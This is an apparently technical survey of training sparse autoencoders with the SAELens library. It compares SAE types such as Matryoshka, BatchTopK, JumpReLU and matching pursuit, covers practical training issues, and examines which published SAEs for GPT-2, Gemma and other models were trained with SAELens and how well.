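‖x − x′(first 4,096)‖² + ‖x − x′(first 8,192)‖² + ‖x − x′(all 16,384)‖²

plus the term for dead latents. The first 4,096 latents have to do well without help from the others, so a general latent among them can't leave "Lily" to a specialist later in the list. SAELens combines this loss with BatchTopK and has supported it since version 6.15.0, which Decode Research released in October 2025.

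Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found much less of this absorption on Gemma 2 2B, and better results in detecting and removing concepts, though reconstruction error was slightly higher. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested losses don't guarantee the same features in every training run. SAELens' maintainers also warn of feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. A very narrow first level makes hedging worse. The extra reconstructions also slow training.

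### Which type to choose

The table gives the labels in SAELens' current training documentation.

| Type | What limits the active latents | Main settings | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L1 penalty on strengths | `l1_coefficient` | Legacy |
| Gated | L1 penalty on the gate | `l1_coefficient` | Legacy |
| TopK | k per activation | `k` | Legacy |
| BatchTopK | k per activation on average | `k` | State of the art |
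| JumpReLU | Learned thresholds and a penalty | `l0_coefficient`, `jumprelu_bandwidth`, `jumprelu_init_threshold` | State of the art |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | k per activation on average | `k`, `matryoshka_widths` | State of the art |
| Matching pursuit | Picks latents one at a time | `residual_threshold`, `max_iterations` | Research |

These labels are recent. In July 2025, SAELens' *Training SAEs* still presented the L1 type as the default. The maintainers added their advice on types only in October, according to Decode Research's release notes. The tutorial still trains a standard SAE, which the maintainers consider a good way to learn the method.

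For a first serious SAE, BatchTopK is the safest choice, because it is easy to train and the user sets L0 directly. The maintainers think JumpReLU may be even better, but it takes more tuning. Matryoshka is worth the extra time if the researcher needs reliable latents for general concepts.

Matching pursuit is mainly for people who study SAE designs. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* describes it as a kind of TopK that chooses one latent, subtracts its contribution from the activation, then looks for the latent that best matches the remainder. Matching pursuit can explain more variance at the same L0, but it can easily be 10 to 100 times slower. The maintainers also caution that higher explained variance doesn't necessarily mean a better SAE.

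### Number formats and interrupted runs

Rounding may partly explain the poor results with bfloat16. In the tutorial, a direction of length 1 has 1,024 entries with a typical size of about 0.03. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in that range are at least 0.0001 apart, while Adam typically changes a weight by about the learning rate, 0.00005, so many updates would leave the weight unchanged after rounding. The maintainers recommend `autocast=True` for speed, which does some calculations in lower precision but can keep the weights in float32.

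Long runs also need protection against crashes. The mid-2024 runner saved a checkpoint if someone interrupted it, but couldn't resume from it. Setting `resume=True` produced the error "Resuming is no longer supported", and the user could only load the saved weights and start a new run. Version 6.17.0 restored resuming on 18 October 2025 through the `resume_from_checkpoint` setting. The tutorial sets `n_checkpoints=0`, so adapting it for a run of many hours requires a higher number.

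### Training on other kinds of model

`SAETrainer` accepts any Python iterator that returns batches of vectors of length d_in, so it doesn't need a language model. The user can also supply a function that evaluates the SAE during training. The SAELens guide to extending the library includes two examples. One trains an SAE on layer 6 activations from a version of GPT-2 that classifies film reviews. The other uses a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In both, the user writes the code that runs the model and collects the activations, and SAELens provides the shuffling buffer and the training loop.

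The examples need changes before they will produce a useful SAE. The classifier example trains on 500,000 activations, or about 122 steps, but its learning rate takes 1,000 steps to warm up, so it would reach only 12% of the intended rate. The vision example has the same problem, with about 244 steps. The classifier code also pads short reviews to 256 tokens and doesn't remove the padding afterwards, so the SAE would use some of its latents to represent padding.

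## Which published SAEs were trained with SAELens

SAELens can load many SAEs that were trained with other code, including some of the best known, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Anyone who wants to repeat a training run, or to judge from published SAEs how well SAELens trains them, needs to know which code trained each one.

### How an SAE reaches Hugging Face

To share SAEs, a user passes `upload_saes_to_huggingface()` a dictionary of them and a repository name. Each key in the dictionary becomes a folder in the repository. SAELens' training documentation recommends using the hook point as the key, so that others can see where in the model the SAE belongs. They can load it with `SAE.from_pretrained()`, giving the repository and the folder.

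A folder typically contains the weights, a settings file called `cfg.json`, and a file recording how often each latent activates. The weights of one GPT-2 small SAE take up 151 MB.

The upload function accepts any SAE object, or the path to one on disk, so an uploaded SAE need not have been trained with SAELens. Bloom and colleagues also explain how to write a custom loader, which converts another library's files into a form that SAELens can use. They invite people to contribute good loaders to SAELens, which can now load many SAEs that were not trained with it.

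### What counts as evidence

The best evidence that an SAE was trained with SAELens is a statement by the people who trained it. A configuration file is also good evidence if it contains the training settings and a field called `sae_lens_training_version`, which gives the version of the library used for training. Someone converting an SAE trained elsewhere would have no reason to fill in that field.

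Hugging Face's SAELens tag is much weaker evidence. The documentation suggests browsing the tag to find SAEs that people have uploaded with the library, but Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* has it too. A `cfg.json` file isn't enough either. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* includes one in each SAE folder, ready for use with SAELens, but links to separate training code called olmo-sae-builder.

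The model card *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, by chanind, lists seven SAEs and shows how to load them, but not how Chanin trained them. The training details are in a LessWrong post and in the training configurations uploaded with the weights.

By this test, several large collections don't count as trained with SAELens. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope and *Gemma Scope 2*. The latter covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights, and its card includes SAELens loading code. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University used its own published code to train Llama Scope, a set of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1 8B. Goodfire trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. SAELens users can work with all of these SAEs, but the SAEs aren't evidence of how well SAELens trains.

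### Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2B

Bloom's 12 GPT-2 small SAEs predate the `sae_lens` package, but the loading example in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* imports from `sae_training`, the main folder of the earlier GitHub repository. Bloom later re-uploaded the weights as `jbloom/GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted` so that people could load them without the old code.

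The residual stream entering each layer has one standard SAE. According to Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB*, each SAE was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in contexts of 128 tokens. Training one took about three hours. A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE of similar quality with twice as many latents on a billion tokens.

Explained variance falls from 99% at layer 0 to 91% at layer 10. Bloom also measured the language model's loss, the average negative log probability it gives to the correct next token, when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the real activations. The loss rose from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. The largest rise, at layer 11, means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 24%. Explained variance was better at layer 11 than at layer 10, so the two measures don't always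 rank the layers in the same order.

L0 rises from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. Some of this increase may come from the training settings rather than the model. Bloom used the same L1 coefficient for every layer, which a reader, Georg Lang, pointed out penalizes later layers less because their activations are larger. At layers 0 and 2, a fifth of the latents were dead. *Feature Splitting SAEs* describes a further set of SAEs for layer 8, trained with the identical method, that lets researchers study how latents divide as an SAE grows.

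*Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs* says that Bloom trained the SAEs for Google's first Gemma 2B model with SAELens, and that each `cfg.json` records the version. It describes them as a "quick and dirty" release to unblock other researchers and says they are probably under-trained. Each SAE has 16,384 latents and reads the residual stream leaving a layer. Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* page for Gemma shows that the layer 6 SAE was trained on FineWeb, another web dataset, with contexts of 1,024 tokens.

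| Layer | L0 | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Loss score | Dead latents (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 2.647 | 2.732 | 99.1% | about 2,500 |
| 6 | 53 | 2.647 | 3.103 | 95.3% | up to 7,000 |
| 12 | 52 | 2.563 | 2.960 | 96.0% | under 200 |

The loss score looks better than it should because, as usually defined, it compares the SAE with setting the activations to zero, which damages the model badly. The figures in the table imply that zeroing the activations gives a loss of about 12, close to that of guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. At layer 6, where the score is 95%, the correct token still gets about 37% less probability than without the SAE.

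The layer 6 SAE is also a useful failed experiment, in which Bloom multiplied the learning rate by ten to see whether training would go faster. L0 fell sooner, but many more latents died, perhaps 43% of the total. jbloom's repository *Gemma-2b-Residual-Stream-SAEs* also has SAEs for layers 10 and 17. According to the card *Gemma 2b*, Bloom used SAELens again for an SAE on layer 12 of the instruction-tuned model.

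### Chanin's Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs

Chanin's *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* is the largest release, by number of SAEs, confirmed to have been trained with SAELens. It was funded by compute money left over at the end of a MATS research programme. The post lists statistics for 50 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 41 on Gemma 2 9B, and there is another set for Gemma 3 1B. All have 32,768 latents and were trained on 750 million tokens of the Pile, a mixed text collection.

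According to the post, these SAEs were trained with a "modified version of SAELens", so the official package may not give the same results. The nested levels have 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Chanin included the two narrowest levels to see which features an SAE learns first, despite the risk of feature hedging. Half of the Gemma 2 2B SAEs use "snap loss", which switches partway through training from the squared L2 norm of the reconstruction error to the unsquared norm, but this made little practical difference.

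On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the SAEs with the ordinary loss explain 92% of the variance at layer 0 and 72% at layer 14. On Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of 60, explained variance falls from 94% at layer 0 to 68% at layer 20 and then partly recovers. These scores are lower than those of the GPT-2 SAEs, but the models, sparsity and SAE types all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer SAEs are worse. Chanin also did little tuning.

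The seven SAEs released with *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* allow a fairer comparison because Chanin trained them all on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens from the Pile. Three use matching pursuit, two use BatchTopK and two are Matryoshka SAEs. At the same L0, the matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best and the Matryoshka SAEs worst. But the matching pursuit SAEs were worst at detecting known concepts in a test with over 140 datasets. They also had the most feature absorption, while the Matryoshka SAEs had the least. These results support the maintainers' caution about explained variance.

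### The Gemma 4 SAEs

Decode Research released SAEs for Google's Gemma 4 E4B in May 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-4-e4b* (2026). Most of what is known about their training comes from another user, atawfeek, in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*. Decode Research's SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and k = 100, trained on a billion tokens of the Pile. Good but indirect evidence suggests they were trained with SAELens. They came with a `runner_cfg.json`, the same kind of training record as in the matching pursuit release, and Neuronpedia credits Chanin, who maintains the library.

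The user atawfeek wanted SAEs for the instruction-tuned version of the model and tried the originals on it. They failed on ordinary text, with an explained variance of −1,008 at layer 7, −268 at layer 21 and −69 at layer 35. A negative score means that the SAE does worse than always guessing the average activation, and at layer 7 its squared error was about a thousand times larger than that guess would give. Further training on about 25 million tokens, 2.5% of the original amount, raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.87. atawfeek saved the adapted SAEs in SAELens' format but doesn't name the code used for the extra training, so it is unclear whether SAELens was used for that step.

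The original SAEs' scores on their own model also depend heavily on the test text. They explained 87% to 89% of the variance on seven short texts, but 19%, 75% and 79% on long passages from the Pile. A tiny number of tokens caused the lower scores. At layer 7, one token in a thousand accounted for 88% of the squared error, and leaving those tokens out raised the score to 90%. A single explained variance figure on a model card may therefore hide a few terrible reconstructions, or hide the fact that the SAE is generally good.

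### Reading a published configuration file

BayesianMonster's *sae_lens_final / cfg.json* shows how much of a run another researcher can reconstruct. The run seems to come from someone learning the library, because the logging project is called `sae_lens_tutorial` and most settings match the tutorial's, although the model, GPT-2 small, is different.

| Fields | Values | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
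| `model_name`, `hook_name` | `gpt2-small`, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` | Where the activations come from |
| `dataset_path`, `context_size`, `prepend_bos` | `NeelNanda/openwebtext-tokenized-9b`, 1,024, true | The text and how the model reads it |
| `architecture`, `d_in`, `d_sae` | standard, 768, 24,576 | The type and size of the SAE |
| `b_dec_init_method`, `decoder_heuristic_init`, `seed` | zeros, true, 42 | The starting weights |
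| `normalize_activations` | `expected_average_only_in` | How SAELens scales the activations |
| `l1_coefficient`, `l1_warm_up_steps` | 5, 1,500 | The sparsity penalty |
| `lr`, `lr_decay_steps` | 0.00005, 6,000 | The learning rate over time |
| `training_tokens`, `train_batch_size_tokens` | 122,880,000, 4,096 | The length of the run: 30,000 updates |
| `dtype`, `autocast` | float32, false | Numerical precision |
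| `sae_lens_training_version` | 3.9.1 | Which release of the library to install |

This is enough to start a very similar run. The last field matters because version 6 dropped some of the other settings in the file, so a researcher would have to install the old release or translate the settings.

The file's `tokens_per_buffer` value, 268,435,456, is misleading. It is the batch size times the context size times the 64 passes in the buffer, which repeats the mistake in the documentation's batch-size formula. With 16 contexts per pass, the real buffer holds up to 1,048,576 activations, or 3.2 GB. A buffer of the stated size would need 825 GB.

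The file has no measures of the SAE's quality, such as L0, explained variance or a count of dead latents, and the fields that could lead to the online training log are empty. It includes the scaling method but not the scaling factor, or whether the weights already include that factor, so a user could feed in activations at the wrong scale and get poor results from a good SAE.

Repeating a training run exactly would require more information. The file gives the dataset's name but not its revision, and it doesn't list the versions of PyTorch or TransformerLens. It also leaves the options for loading the language model empty, so they depend on the defaults at the time of the run. The documentation recommends changing one of these options, `center_writing_weights`, which affects the activations. Local changes to the code, like those used for Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs, also can't be identified from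 a version number.

In newer releases, the training settings are in `runner_cfg.json`, so a researcher who opens only `cfg.json` may miss them.

### How large the runs have been

The table leaves out SAEs whose size or training isn't documented well enough to compare.

| Language model | SAE types | Layers | Latents | Tokens per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Standard | All 12 | 24,576 | 300 million |
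| Gemma 2B | Standard | 0, 6, 12 | 16,384 | Not on the card |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0–24 | 32,768 | 750 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | Matryoshka | 0–40 | 32,768 | 750 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matching pursuit, BatchTopK, Matryoshka | 12 | About 32,000 | 300 million |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Matryoshka | 7, 21, 35 | 65,536 | 1 billion |

All of these SAEs read the residual stream, and none uses JumpReLU training, despite the maintainers' high opinion of it.

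Training these SAEs is within reach of a small research group. In the matching pursuit comparison, a conventional SAE took about two hours to train on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, at roughly 42,000 tokens per second. At that speed, one of the 750-million-token SAEs for Gemma 2 2B would take about five hours, and all 50 would take about 250 hours. The matching pursuit SAEs without a fixed number of latents took about 24 hours each.

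Gemma 2 9B is the largest language model in the confirmed group. By comparison, Gemma Scope 2 covers a model with 27 billion weights, and Goodfire's larger Llama model has 70 billion. SAELens may also have been used on larger models. Chanin's other SAEs on Neuronpedia include some for Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, and the repository with the Gemma 4 E4B SAEs also has one for layer 30 of Gemma 4 31B, with about 131,000 latents. Neuronpedia shows no configuration for that SAE. If its training record confirms that it was trained with SAELens, Gemma 4 31B would be the largest language model in the group, at more than three times the size of Gemma 2 9B.
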